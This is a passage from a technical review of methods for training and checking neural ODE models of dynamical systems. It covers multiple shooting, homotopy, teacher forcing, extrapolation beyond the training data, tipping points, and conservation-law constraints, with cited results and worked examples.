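4. Compute the loss as the squared distance from the data plus a matching penalty, β Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ(end) − sᵢ₊₁‖², where x̂ᵢ(end) is the predicted state at the end of segment i.
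5. Adjust the weights and the starting states together.

When the gaps in the penalty reach zero, the segments join into one trajectory. Until then, no error can build up over more than one segment, so the loss stays fairly smooth. *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) imposes the matching conditions as exact constraints instead. It notes that if the segments are one step long and the conditions are dropped, the method reduces to one-step fitting, with the same risk that small errors build up when the model is used.

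There are few extra unknowns, at most ten for five segments of a two-component system. Choosing β is harder. If it is too small, the segments fit the data separately and never form a trajectory that the field could produce, but raising it too far brings back the difficulties of full-trajectory fitting.

Some versions avoid the extra unknowns by starting each segment from the observed state. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) does this for a predator-prey model, which reduces the number of solver steps per segment from as many as 378 to 42. Because noise in the observed states biases the result, the method uses these segments only early in training and corrects the remaining bias in a second phase. Starting from observed states also requires observations of every component of the state, whereas fitting the starting states does not.

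Multiple shooting never runs the model for longer than one segment during training, so the loss doesn't directly reward a field whose errors stay small over a long forecast. Persson and colleagues address this weakness by merging the segments as training proceeds. With a record from 0 to 10 and five segments, the first stage uses 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. The second uses overlapping segments twice as long: 0–4, 2–6, 4–8 and 6–10. The fifth uses only 0–10, so its loss is the same as in full-trajectory fitting. They spend a third of the training on the first four stages and the rest on the last.

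The tests covered four problems with neural ODEs or UDEs, each with 100 random initialisations, and eight conventional models of biological systems with real data. The method trained faster and more reliably than the alternatives, which included plain multiple shooting and a gradually lengthening window. On data held out for forecasting, the paper claims only that it ranked among the best methods. The merging therefore improves the fit more than the forecast, but the method is a good default because it also handles sparse, noisy and partly observed data. The matching penalty also needs less tuning because there are no gaps left to penalise by the last stage.

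### Homotopy

Homotopy, in this context, means solving an easy version of a problem and gradually changing it into the hard one. Ko and colleagues make the fit easy by adding a pull towards the data:

dx̂/dt = f_θ(x̂) − K(x̂ − x_data(t))

Here x_data(t) is a smooth curve through the observations and K is the strength of the pull. The procedure is:

1. Fit the smooth curve to the observations.
2. Start with a large K and train on the whole record for 100 to 300 passes.
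3. Reduce K and continue from the current weights. The first reduction is the largest: on the predator-prey data, K went from 6 to about 3.5.
4. Repeat for six to eight stages, until the pull is gone.
5. Throughout, also run the model without the pull, and keep the weights that do best in that test.

This works because the pull subtracts K from the one-sided growth rate μ, defined in the section on error growth. If K is larger than μ, errors shrink, the prediction stays near the data and gradients cannot explode. A field error of d then produces a forecast error of at most d/(K − μ). With K = 10 and μ = 0, a field error of 0.5 moves the prediction by at most 0.05. For the same reason, K cannot be too large. Ko and colleagues found that the loss became completely flat when it was, because the prediction followed the data whatever the weights were.

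The method needs observations of every component it pulls, dense enough to fit a smooth curve, and each pass runs the solver twice. But it needed far fewer passes. On the predator-prey data, it reached its best fit after 200 to 300 passes, while ordinary training took over 3,000.

Ko and colleagues compared the three methods by forecasting beyond the training record for a period equal to its length. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over three training runs.

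| System and model | Full trajectory | Multiple shooting | Homotopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, neural ODE | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Predator-prey, UDE | 63 | 2.6 | 0.077 |
| Double pendulum, neural ODE | 9.4 | 27 | 10 |
| Double pendulum, velocity equations known | 16 | 24 | 4.3 |
| Lorenz, neural ODE | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.93 |

On the double pendulum data, which are real measurements, multiple shooting fitted better than ordinary training but forecast worse. Ko and colleagues give the explanation above, that the model was never trained on long runs. Homotopy did best in four of the five rows. In the third row it was slightly behind ordinary training, although the published table marks homotopy's result in bold as the best. Only the larger differences deserve much trust, because each method had three runs and the standard error for the predator-prey UDE trained on full trajectories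 was nearly as large as the mean.

### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing comes from training recurrent networks, which advance a state in discrete steps. In its original form, it gives the model the observed state before every step, so it is the same as one-step fitting. Later versions correct the state less often or only partially.

Sparse teacher forcing replaces the model's state with the observed one at regular intervals, often about one Lyapunov time apart. Generalised teacher forcing makes a partial correction at every step. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) sets out the procedure:

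1. Start from the first observed state of a training sequence.
2. Before each step, replace the model's state with a mixture: a fraction α of the observed state and 1 − α of the model's own.
3. Advance the mixture by one step and store the prediction.
4. At the end of the sequence, compare all the predictions with the observations and adjust the weights.

Each correction multiplies both the gap between model and data and the gradient by 1 − α. On the Lorenz system with observations every 0.1 time units, errors grow by about 9.5 per cent per step on average, so α = 0.09 is just enough to offset the growth. With α = 0.5, the influence of a state on predictions ten steps later falls to about 0.2 per cent. The gradient then contains almost no information about effects that take a whole time unit to develop. Durstewitz and colleagues therefore advise using the least forcing that keeps the trajectories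 from diverging.

Teacher forcing and homotopy are closely related. A pull of strength K acting for a time h closes a fraction 1 − e^(−Kh) of the gap, and Ko and colleagues note that applying the pull in short bursts at the observation times is mathematically equivalent to teacher forcing. In practice, homotopy differs by removing the pull by the end of training. A modeller who keeps α fixed fits the model with constant corrections that it will not receive when forecasting. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) shows that the shape of the forced loss need not match that of any loss for the freely running model. With teacher forcing, too, it is sensible to choose between models by running them without forcing, as in the last step of Ko and colleagues' procedure.

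The benefit of teacher forcing depends on the system. *Merging Memory and Space* (2025) trained networks that advance whole fields, such as fluid flows, with and without it. On a set of two-dimensional flows, teacher forcing cut the relative error from 0.055 to 0.035 in one case and from 0.039 to 0.022 in another. On the one-dimensional Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it made training slower and less stable, and the final errors were higher. More elaborate schedules may not justify their added complexity, since Nayanananda and Xie found no consistent benefit from adapting the training length to local instability.

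### Restarting a forecast from observations

Restarts can also limit error after training, if new observations arrive while the forecast is running. Li and Matzakos develop a scheme that chooses the restart times from the training data:

1. Set an error tolerance ε. Train a network from the true state at the start of the record, over a limited stretch of time.
2. Run the network over all the remaining data, from many starting states, and find the first time at which any error exceeds ε.
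3. End the window there. Open a new one with its own network, which starts from the true state at that time and from a copy of the previous weights.
4. Continue until the windows cover the record.

In use, the forecast switches networks at the same times and takes the observed state at each switch. If every window meets the tolerance, the error never exceeds ε, however many windows there are. Without the observations, each network has to start from the previous one's prediction. The bound for N windows of length τ is then

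ε(e^(NLτ) − 1)/(e^(Lτ) − 1)

where L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the true and learned fields. Suppose that each window adds an error of 0.01, that there are five windows, and that errors grow by a factor of e in each (Lτ = 1). Restarts from observed states keep the error at 0.01. If the predictions are chained, the first window's error can grow 55-fold by the end, the second's 20-fold and so on, and the total can reach about 0.86. The Grönwall factor still applies in both cases, but each restart limits it to a single window.

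Li and Matzakos tested the scheme on the Duffing equation, which describes a weight moving between two resting positions while an outside force shakes it. The record ran to time 15, and the error tolerance was 0.5. The algorithm chose two windows, of lengths 10.4 and 4.6. The largest error was 0.519, slightly over the tolerance because the algorithm also enforces a minimum window length. A single network trained for the same number of steps reached an error of 1.98, about four times the tolerance.

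The restart cannot explain all of this difference. The single network exceeded the tolerance from early on, but the windowed forecast received its first new observation only at time 10.4. Until then it too came from one network, which probably did better because it had a shorter stretch to fit. The windowed forecast also used two networks in total, each the same size as the single one.

In the pendulum experiment, Li and Matzakos tested the effect of restarting from data by running the same eight trained networks with and without restarts. The error fell from the 3.74 reported earlier, when the networks were chained together, to 0.58 when each started from the true state. The number of windows grew faster than the length of the record, from 3 for 5 time units to 8, 15 and 23 for 10, 15 and 20. With stricter tolerances of 0.35 and 0.25, the algorithm reached its limit of 15 windows by about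 time 9 and left the rest of the record uncovered. Li and Matzakos recommend larger networks in that case, since more windows would not help.

The guarantee covers only the period of the training data. Each network applies to one time window, and after the last window there is no network to switch to. Forecasting further requires a single field that applies at all times, with restarts added. Each restart needs an observation of the full state at the moment of the switch. A two-week forecast issued today cannot use next week's measurements, so restarts turn a long forecast into a series of short ones without extending any of them. A published plot in which the model restarts from data every few time units shows how accurate the short forecasts are, even if the curve looks like one long run.

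Real observations also contain errors, which affect how often a restart is needed. With a starting error of 1 per cent of σ, even a good model's forecast of a chaotic system stays accurate for only about four Lyapunov times (see the section on measuring failure). Restarting much more often can make the forecast less accurate. If the forecast error is still only 0.01 and the measurement error is 0.02, replacing the forecast with the measurement doubles the error. If the two errors are independent, the best weighted average of the forecast and the measurement reduces the error to about 0.009.

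### Warning signs that do not need the true trajectory

Between observations, a forecaster cannot measure the error but can sometimes detect that it is large. One method compares the model's prediction from one long step with its prediction from two steps half as long. The true system would reach the same state either way, so if the two predictions disagree, at least one is wrong.

Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, tested this on networks that take the current state and a time T and jump directly to the state T later in one evaluation, without a solver. They trained the networks on jumps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 time steps, so that for every jump longer than one step, the training set also includes a jump half as long. The warning signal is the distance between the result of one jump of length T and the result of two consecutive jumps of length T/2.

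They scored the signal by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random forecast from the quarter with the largest true errors has a larger warning signal than a random forecast from the rest. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that ranks every forecast in that quarter above all the others scores 1.

One test system, Euler 2D, simulates a gas flow with shock waves. When Lakshmanan and Chopra tested jumps of up to 96 steps, 1.5 times the longest in training, AUROC was 0.96–1.00. They explain that errors grew so quickly beyond the trained range that bad forecasts were easy to identify. On the Oregonator, a model of a chemical reaction with travelling fronts, AUROC was 0.81–0.97 for jumps of up to 128 steps and fell to 0.71–0.86 at 160 steps.

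The drop may occur because the half-steps become longer than any jump in training. The longest trained jump was 64 steps, so for jumps of up to 128 steps the half-steps were still reliable enough to check the long step. At 160, the half-steps are 80 steps long, and both sides of the comparison are extrapolations. The Euler tests never went that far. If this explanation is right, the check works up to about twice the longest trained jump.

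The Euler figures may also be somewhat high through luck. Within the trained range, the model behind the main results scored 0.82 to 1.00, but the averages over three newly trained models were 0.70 to 0.87. The signal also failed outright at one jump length for a bouncing ball with unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, where AUROC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

Where it works, the signal can help decide which forecasts to replace. When Lakshmanan and Chopra used a conventional solver for the quarter of forecasts with the largest signals, the average error at 64 steps fell by 43 to 52 per cent. Replacing a random quarter would have cut it by 25 per cent. A forecaster without a trusted solver could use the signal to decide when to take a new measurement.

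Agreement between the two results does not show that either is right. Lakshmanan and Chopra also trained networks only to make the long step agree with the half-steps, and these networks learned to return their input unchanged, passing the check almost perfectly without predicting how the system changes. The size of the disagreement also does not give the size of the error. Conventional solvers estimate their error from a similar comparison, but *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026) cautions that these estimates assume smaller steps are more accurate, which may not hold for a neural model.

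For a neural ODE, the check is much weaker. A solver that integrates a fixed field to time T passes through the state at T/2, so one long run and two half-length runs agree even if the field is badly wrong. Comparing solver steps of different sizes, as in the previous section, tests only the solver. Disagreement between several models trained from different random seeds is a better signal. In Lakshmanan and Chopra's tests, the spread among three networks had an average AUROC of 0.77, against 0.82 for the half-step check. Using the spread requires training three models instead of one, and it misses any error that all three share.

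## Checking whether the forecast enters states the data did not cover

Cutting a record into segments helps training only near the recorded states. The loss doesn't measure errors elsewhere in the state space, so a forecast that goes there relies on outputs determined mainly by the network's architecture and random initial weights.

### Network values far from the data

Many neural ODEs use units that level off, such as tanh or sigmoid. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, show that the output of such a network with a single input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to plus or minus infinity. How far from the data this happens depends on the weights. A ReLU unit returns zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The output of a single-input network of ReLU units is made of straight segments, so it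 eventually follows a straight line.

Because the data alone do not determine this continuation, Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed unless the modeller restricts the kind of function allowed.

A model that extrapolates wrongly beyond its training data sometimes still forecasts the correct long-term state. For example, a tanh network trained on the system dx/dt = x − x³ with states from 0.1 to 2 might level off at −6, the true rate at x = 2, when the true rate at x = 4 is −60. If so, its forecast from x = 4 takes 0.33 time units to reach x = 2 instead of 0.11, but it still settles at x = 1, as the true system does.

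### A model with a missing rest point

Forecasts of the same system can also go badly wrong. The system has stable rest points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, so every trajectory that starts at a positive value approaches 1, and every trajectory that starts at a negative value approaches −1. Suppose all the training data come from positive starts.

We can add a term cx⁴ to the field for negative x only. The two halves join smoothly at 0, and the field fits the data perfectly for every c. With c = 1, the lower rest point moves from −1 to about −0.75. With c = −1, it disappears, and every trajectory that starts at negative x goes to minus infinity.

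At x = 0.1, the left edge of the data, the true rate is 0.099. A tanh network's output may stay near that value further left, in which case forecasts from every negative state would rise slowly and end at 1. If the true system started at −1, it would stay there, but the forecast would reach the training region after about 11 time units and finish with an error of 2.

All these models forecast correctly from every starting value between 0.1 and 2, however long the horizon, so tests on later times or on new starting values in that range would not reveal the missing rest point. The missing point doesn't matter if the real system always stays positive, but one disturbance that pushes the system below zero makes the forecast useless.

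### Basins of attraction as domains

A multistable system has more than one attractor, each with its own basin of attraction. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) treat each basin as a separate domain and ask whether a model trained on some basins also reproduces the others. They define two errors and, in practice, average them over a grid of starting states.

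The statistical error compares where the true and learned trajectories spend their time. For each start, they run both systems and collect the states that each visits. They then project both sets of states onto a line, measure how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other, and average over many random lines. (The section on chaotic systems covers distances between distributions more generally.)

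The topological error is the share of starting states from which the learned system ends up with the wrong long-run behaviour. A starting state passes only if every Lyapunov exponent has the right sign, the largest exponent is within a set tolerance of its true value (25 per cent in the reported tests), and the true and learned attractors lie close together.

In the tanh example, with starting points spread evenly from −2 to 2, half of them lead to the wrong rest point, so the topological error is 0.5. Over a long run, the statistical error is about 1, because half the trajectories settle at the right point and the other half settle 2 units away from it.

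Göring and colleagues prove that when a model misses an attractor, its statistical and topological errors are both proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. A model that misses only a small basin can therefore still score well. The score also depends on the region tested. When the starting points range from −1 to 2, the same model's topological error falls to a third. For the statistical error, the constant of proportionality depends on how much the true and learned trajectories differ.

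### What the theorem on black-box models assumes

Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the chosen class that has zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the others. They prove that multistable systems are not strictly learnable when the class contains every vector field with continuous first derivatives. Infinitely many such fields have zero error on the training basins but at least some fixed positive error elsewhere. The fields with different values of c are a small example.

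The proof assumes a bounded state space that the basins fill, except for a set of zero volume. It also assumes that the unseen part contains at least one region from which trajectories never reach some other region. The result holds even when the data cover the training basins completely, so collecting more data there cannot remove the ambiguity.

The theorem describes which fields fit the data, but not which of those fields a particular training method will find. Forecasts that stay within one well-sampled basin can be long and accurate, and the theorem does not limit them. It does not guarantee their accuracy either, because it assumes a model that is already perfect throughout the training basin, while a real record may cover only part of that basin.

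Restricting the class of models can remove the ambiguity. Göring and colleagues analyse SINDy, which chooses its terms from a list. If the list contains the right terms, one trajectory is enough to identify the field everywhere, unless some combination of the terms is zero all along that trajectory. A trajectory of ẋ = x − x³ from 0.1 towards 1 covers a whole interval, and a cubic is zero throughout an interval only if all its coefficients are zero. With a list of powers up to x³, SINDy therefore recovers the unseen rest point at −1. On the circular orbit in the first section, however, 1 − q² − v² is zero all the way round, so even the correct list leaves c undetermined.

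### Experiments with one basin hidden

Göring and colleagues tested flexible models on the Duffing system without an outside force:

dx/dt = y
dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

The system is a damped weight that can come to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. Each resting point has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. A recurrent neural network, a neural ODE and a reservoir computer were each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. A reservoir computer is a random recurrent network in which training adjusts only a linear output layer. The models reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalise properly to the other basin.

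When trained on data from both basins, the models had statistical errors of only 0.0014 to 0.0027, so their architectures could represent both. Göring and colleagues also trained the recurrent network on more trajectories from a single basin, which made no difference. SINDy, trained on one basin, recovered both when its list of candidate terms included the cubic term and failed when it did not. On a system with two chaotic attractors, the flexible models again failed on the unseen basin, and the neural ODEs' forecasts diverged for many starting states.

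Part of the explanation is that the recurrent networks had a single rest point before training, when initialised with the small weights that modellers normally use. Training on one basin can also remove an attractor that the model already had. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had learned both basins and trained them further on data from only one. The error on that basin stayed about the same, while the error on the other rose about 20-fold.

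In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) obtained the opposite result on the same Duffing system. They trained a reservoir computer with 75 units on ten trajectories, all of which ended at the left-hand rest point. It also inferred the right-hand rest point, and correctly predicted where trajectories would end for most starting states on a 150 by 150 grid. It did this even when given only the position x. Its mistakes were mainly near the boundary between the basins, where a small error can change the outcome.

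The model's accuracy depended heavily on where the training trajectories started. When their initial positions and velocities ranged from −10 to 10, the model worked across the whole test grid. With ranges of ±8 and ±6, it still found the unseen rest point but made errors in the outer parts of the grid. With ±4, it placed a false attractor near x = 1.11 and missed the real one at 3.16. With ranges wider than about ±7, reservoirs trained on one basin did as well as those trained on both, but both became less accurate when test trajectories started far outside the training range.

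The shape of the trajectories may explain this. A weight that starts far out has enough energy to swing across both sides before settling on one. Its path through position and velocity loops around both rest points, so the wide training set probably surrounded the "unseen" one with data. If so, distance from the training states matters more than which basin a state is in. Norton and colleagues also suggest that fitting the output layer by penalised linear regression may favour simple fields. The two studies used different numbers of trajectories, reservoir settings and initial observations, and neither tested which difference was responsible.

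Norton and colleagues' harder test used a pendulum that swings over three magnets and comes to rest above one of them. A reservoir with 2,500 units, trained on 100 trajectories from one basin, predicted the right magnet for 67 per cent of starts, compared with 47 per cent for guessing the nearest magnet. In one of the unseen basins, the model predicted that the pendulum would settle into a small repeating orbit near the magnet instead of coming to rest.

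### Polynomial networks

Fronk and Petzold (2022), in *Interpretable Polynomial Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, restricted the learned vector field to polynomials in the state by using networks that multiply linear layers together and have no tanh or ReLU units. After training, a modeller can write out the polynomial and read its coefficients.

A tanh network and a polynomial network, both trained on predator-prey data from times 0 to 10, forecast accurately to time 40. Their plotted trajectories were almost indistinguishable, but plots of their learned fields showed that the tanh network was accurate near the recorded cycle and wrong away from it. The second-degree polynomial matched the true field everywhere and recovered its coefficients to six significant figures.

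On the van der Pol oscillator, which has a stable limit cycle, the tanh network likewise followed the training trajectory well past the end of the data, but a forecast from a distant start never joined the cycle. Fronk and Petzold also studied a shrinking spiral with cubic rates, like the one in the first section on which Onken and Ruthotto's models failed. The tanh network stayed accurate for about 15 time units past the data. Fronk and Petzold suspect it then failed because few data lay near the centre of the spiral, which supports the explanation in the first section.

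All these true equations were polynomials, and the data had no noise. When the true field was cos y and −sin x, a sixth-degree polynomial network reproduced only its rough structure, though it still did better than the tanh network. A polynomial that is only approximately right can also produce larger errors than a tanh network, because a sixth-degree error grows 64-fold when the distance doubles.

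### Hubs that reach new states

When many units interact on a graph, a forecast can enter states the training data did not cover, even if every unit starts within the training range. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, trained neural ODEs on graphs with 64 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 8,192. They simulated an epidemic, chemical reactions, gene regulation, population dynamics and brain activity. Each model had one neural network for a node's own behaviour and two for its interactions with its neighbours. The true equations have the same structure, so the test was close to a best case.

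The results depended mainly on the type of system and on degree heterogeneity, which is high when a few nodes, called hubs, have far more neighbours than average. Errors stayed nearly constant as the graph grew if it had no large hubs, but rose noticeably on very heterogeneous graphs for every system except the epidemic. Clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be connected to each other, mattered less.

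Laber and colleagues trace much of this to the states that hubs reach. In their population model, a node's state x follows

dx/dt = −0.5x² + Σ √xⱼ

where the sum runs over its neighbours. If k neighbours all have the state x̄, the node comes to rest at √(2k√x̄). A hub with 100 times as many neighbours therefore settles at ten times the value, which may be far above anything in the training data. In the epidemic model, the state is the probability of infection and cannot exceed 1, however many neighbours the node has.

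The learned systems still settled at stable rest points on the large heterogeneous graphs, but these points were often in the wrong place, so a forecast that settles smoothly can still be wrong.

### Bifurcations and tipping points

So far the state has changed while the rule stayed fixed. But most rules contain parameters, such as a temperature or a harvesting rate, that can also change. A bifurcation occurs at a parameter value where a small change alters the system's type of behaviour, for example by removing a rest point or starting an oscillation. When that change abruptly moves the system to a different state, people often call it a tipping point.

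Adding a constant push p to the earlier example gives dx/dt = p + x − x³. As p rises from 0, the lower rest point moves up from −1. At p = 0.385 it reaches −0.58, where it meets the unstable rest point and both vanish. A system resting there then moves to the upper rest point, now near 1.15, and lowering p slightly does not bring it back.

A model needs the parameter p as an input to forecast across a bifurcation, so that the field is f_θ(x, p). In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Learning and Extrapolating System Dynamics Across Bifurcations* (2025), van Tegelen, van Voorn and colleagues trained neural ODEs of this kind on some parameter values and tested them on others. On the Lorenz system, a model trained only where trajectories settle to rest predicted the onset of chaos at nearly the right parameter value. On the Rössler system, a model trained on chaos recovered the repeating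 orbits at lower parameter values but also predicted one false bifurcation.

Their predator-prey model has three regimes. As harvesting of the prey increases, the populations first coexist steadily, then cycle, then die out. Van Tegelen and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds on each choice of data:

| Training data | Predictions outside the data |
|---|---|
| Steady coexistence and cycles | All five predicted the collapse |
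| Cycles only | The best predicted both the collapse and steady coexistence, others failed |
| Steady coexistence only | All five predicted cycles, none predicted the collapse |

The collapse depends on the field near the axis where there are no predators, and the steady-coexistence data gave too little information about that region. Even the successful models did not learn that zero prey and zero predators is a rest point, because no training trajectory went there. The models also had some help from theory, through a loss term that penalized flow across the axes because an extinct species cannot reappear. The next section covers such constraints.

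Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, examine models that learn a whole family of systems at once. The systems share a network, and each has one or more numbers of its own, called features, that shift the network's weights in proportion. After training, the features often track the real parameter that differs between the systems, so extending them should give forecasts for new parameter values. Trede and colleagues identify three reasons why this fails:

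- **Too many effects.** A real parameter usually changes only a few entries of the Jacobian, and in the Lorenz system the usual control parameter changes just one. An unrestricted feature changes nearly all of them. The unwanted changes may be too small to notice within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance beyond it and can create false bifurcations. The remedy is a penalty that pushes most of the feature's effects to zero.
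- **Linked positions and growth rates.** In the Lorenz system, the x and y coordinates of the rest points grow as the square root of the parameter's excess over 1, while the Jacobian at a fixed state changes linearly. A single feature cannot follow both patterns far outside the data. Feature splitting uses one feature for the weights that affect the Jacobian and another for those that only shift the field.
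- **Discrete time steps.** If dx/dt = px, one step of length h multiplies x by e^(ph), or about 1 + ph + (ph)²/2. A step-by-step model whose weights change linearly with the feature can extrapolate only the part 1 + ph. The missing term is 0.005 when ph = 0.1 and 0.125 when ph = 0.5. Trede and colleagues turn this term into a limit on how far to extrapolate: with a tolerance of 0.005, the example is reliable up to ph = 0.1. Neural ODEs avoid this problem because they learn the rate of change directly.

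Neural ODEs trained with the sparsity penalty on the resting regime of the Lorenz system stayed accurate into the chaotic regime, while those trained without it failed at the transition. On the Selkov system, a model of chemical oscillations, models that used feature splitting and were trained only where the system comes to rest predicted where the oscillation starts and where it stops again. Adding a second feature without splitting did not have this effect.

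These remedies assume that the parameter affects few parts of the system and enters the equations in one simple form. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere. Training does not require the parameter's values, but to forecast, they fitted a formula to the learned features and extrapolated it, and that formula can also be wrong.

### When the rule drifts after the window

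In these experiments, the parameter stayed constant along each trajectory. In practice it may keep changing, so the rule at the time of the forecast may differ from the one that produced the data.

Suppose p in the example above starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per time unit, and the data end at time 30. By then the state has moved only from −1 to about −0.79, never faster than about 0.012 per time unit. The lower rest point vanishes at time 38.5, and by time 50 the system has jumped to about 1.2, reaching speeds above 0.8 on the way. A model f_θ(x) cannot represent this properly because it assigns one rate of change to each state, while the true rate at a given state depends on when the system reaches it.

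If recordings of p exist, adding p as an input corrects the model's form. But the forecaster then needs future values of p, and the forecast still extrapolates once p leaves its recorded range. Using time as the input instead causes the difficulties described in the first section. Trede and colleagues point out that earlier time-dependent models predicted behaviour past some tipping points, but often relied on measured parameters or on how trajectories behave near the transition. Van Tegelen and colleagues expect their method to extend to drifting parameters but did not test it.

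Systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and the data may show this. In the example, small disturbances around the lower rest point die away at a rate of 2 when p = 0 but only 0.86 when p = 0.3, and the rate reaches zero at the tipping point. A smooth record with no disturbances will not show the slowing. Van Tegelen and colleagues also caution that some tipping points occur without it, including those that depend on the large-scale structure of the field.

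### A check for coverage

These steps do not need the true trajectory.

1. Measure how far the forecast goes from the data. Divide each component by its standard deviation in the training set, and find the distance from every predicted state to the nearest training state. To see what is normal, compute the distance from each training state to the nearest state on a different training trajectory. Mark the first time the forecast exceeds, say, the 99th percentile of those distances. Treat parameters and any time input as extra components. With a single trajectory there is no such comparison, and even a small distance may matter: the circle in the first section had data all the way round and none on either side.

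2. Plot the field along the forecast. With two components, draw the arrows over the training states and the predicted path. With more, plot each component's rate of change along the path and compare it with the range in the training data. A rate that becomes constant far from the data suggests that the units have levelled off. Also run the model from many starts and list where it settles. An attractor with no training data nearby needs independent evidence, and so does the absence of one where theory or experience suggests it should be.

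3. Retrain with at least five random seeds and evaluate all the fields at the same predicted states. Comparing the fields directly shows where the disagreement begins, whereas separate forecasts soon drift to different states. If the spread is a large fraction of the average rate of change, the data do not determine the field there. Include a network with a different type of unit, such as ReLU instead of tanh, because models with the same architecture may share the same wrong continuation.

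Models trained from different seeds can agree and still share an error, as they did when van Tegelen and colleagues trained only on steady coexistence. The distance check can also miss errors because it uses predicted states. If the real system leaves the region covered by the training data but the model stays inside it, the distance remains small. This can happen when an unrecorded parameter changes, or when the learned field doesn't include the path the real system takes out of that region.

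If the forecast fails the check, the most direct remedy is to collect data from the region it enters. An experimenter can start the system there, or push it there and record how it returns. Norton and colleagues' results suggest that a few widely spread starting points work better than many similar ones. If new data cannot be collected, ending the forecast where coverage ends is safer, unless known equations can supply the missing part of the field.

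## Building known laws into the model

When nobody can collect data from the region a forecast enters, existing knowledge may supply part of the field. An engineer may know that a closed system conserves energy, or a chemist that a reaction neither creates nor destroys atoms. A modeller can use such a law in four ways, each assuming or enforcing more than the one before. A penalty, or soft constraint, discourages violations during training. A correction pushes the forecast back when it violates the law. A hard constraint builds the law into the architecture so that the model cannot violate it. A universal differential equation (UDE) includes known terms of the equation itself.

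The frictionless spring from the first section can show how they differ. Its energy, E = (q² + v²)/2, never changes, so a state that starts at radius 1 stays there. Suppose a network has learned this field instead:

dq/dt = 0.05q + 1.01v
dv/dt = −1.01q + 0.05v

The learned oscillation grows at a rate of 0.05 and turns 1 per cent too fast. By time 60 its amplitude is 20 times too large. With an error threshold of 0.4, its valid prediction time is about 6.6.

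### A penalty for breaking the law

The penalty is an extra term in the loss:

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + λ (1/K) Σₖ [E(x̂(tₖ)) − E₀]²

L_data is the usual mean squared error, E₀ is the energy at the start, and λ sets the weight given to violations. The K checking times tₖ need no observations, so they can lie beyond the training window.

The penalty acts only during training, so any error it leaves in the model can build up over the forecast. If the penalty cuts the false growth rate from 0.05 to 0.001, the oscillation is 6 per cent too large at time 60 and 82 per cent too large at time 600.

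The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) fixed it at 10 in several tests in *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation*. On simulated reactions among nitrogen oxides, the penalty reduced violations of atom conservation about 60-fold, but the mean squared error rose from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.011. From a similar result on another system, they conclude that soft constraints fundamentally conflict with fitting the data. That seems too strong, because the true solution both conserves atoms and fits the data. The larger error more likely came from a badly chosen weight or incomplete training.

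### A correction that pulls the state back

White and colleagues add the law to the differential equation, so that it also acts during the forecast. Their stabilised neural differential equation is

dx/dt = f_θ(x) − γ G⁺(x) g(x)

The function g measures the violation and is zero when the law holds. G is the matrix of its derivatives, and the pseudoinverse G⁺ converts a small violation into the shortest move that would remove it. The constant γ sets the strength of the correction. For the spring, g = E − E₀ and the correction is

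−γ (E − E₀) (q, v)/(q² + v²)

It points inwards when the energy is too high and outwards when it is too low. Each trajectory returns to its own starting energy, whereas every trajectory in the first section's fields with positive c ended on the same circle.

The violation changes at the rate dg/dt = G f_θ − γg. White and colleagues prove that the allowed set attracts nearby trajectories if γ is large enough. Their proof assumes that the network's field preserves the law at states where it already holds, a condition that a trained network rarely meets exactly. In the spring example, the false growth keeps pushing the forecast outwards, so it settles where the push and the correction balance, at radius 1.054 with γ = 1 and 1.006 with γ = 8.

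White and colleagues tested the method on orbits, a spinning rigid body, an electrical converter, a robot arm and a double pendulum. No stabilised model diverged in several thousand trials. They judged divergence by stable time (see the section on measuring failure), so the result rules out blow-up but not large errors. The plain neural ODE's forecasts diverged in all 100 of the 200-second orbit tests, half of them within about 122 seconds. On the rigid body, more than half of its forecasts remained stable for the full 1,600 seconds.

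Training took roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as long with the correction. Forecasts ran slightly faster in the orbit test because the solver rejected fewer trial steps. White and colleagues found that the method began to work at a γ of about 1 and stayed effective until the equations became stiff at a γ of about 100.

The correction needs an explicit formula for the conserved quantity, and it takes the target value from the starting state. If a measurement puts the spring at radius 1.05 instead of 1, the correction preserves that error for the whole forecast.

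### An architecture that cannot break the law

Projection removes the part of the learned field that would change the conserved quantity:

dx/dt = f_θ(x) − G⁺(x) G(x) f_θ(x)

For the spring, this deletes the terms 0.05q and 0.05v and leaves the rest unchanged. The energy then stays constant apart from solver errors, which the section on solvers covers.

If the formula for the energy is unknown, a network can learn the energy instead of the field. A Hamiltonian neural network has one output, H_θ, and obtains the rates of change from its slopes:

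dq/dt = ∂H_θ/∂v
dv/dt = −∂H_θ/∂q

The two contributions to dH_θ/dt cancel, so H_θ stays constant for any weights. But H_θ is only the network's estimate of the energy, and the true energy can still vary. When White and colleagues tried such a network on the orbit problem, it conserved angular momentum at first but became unstable after about 50 seconds.

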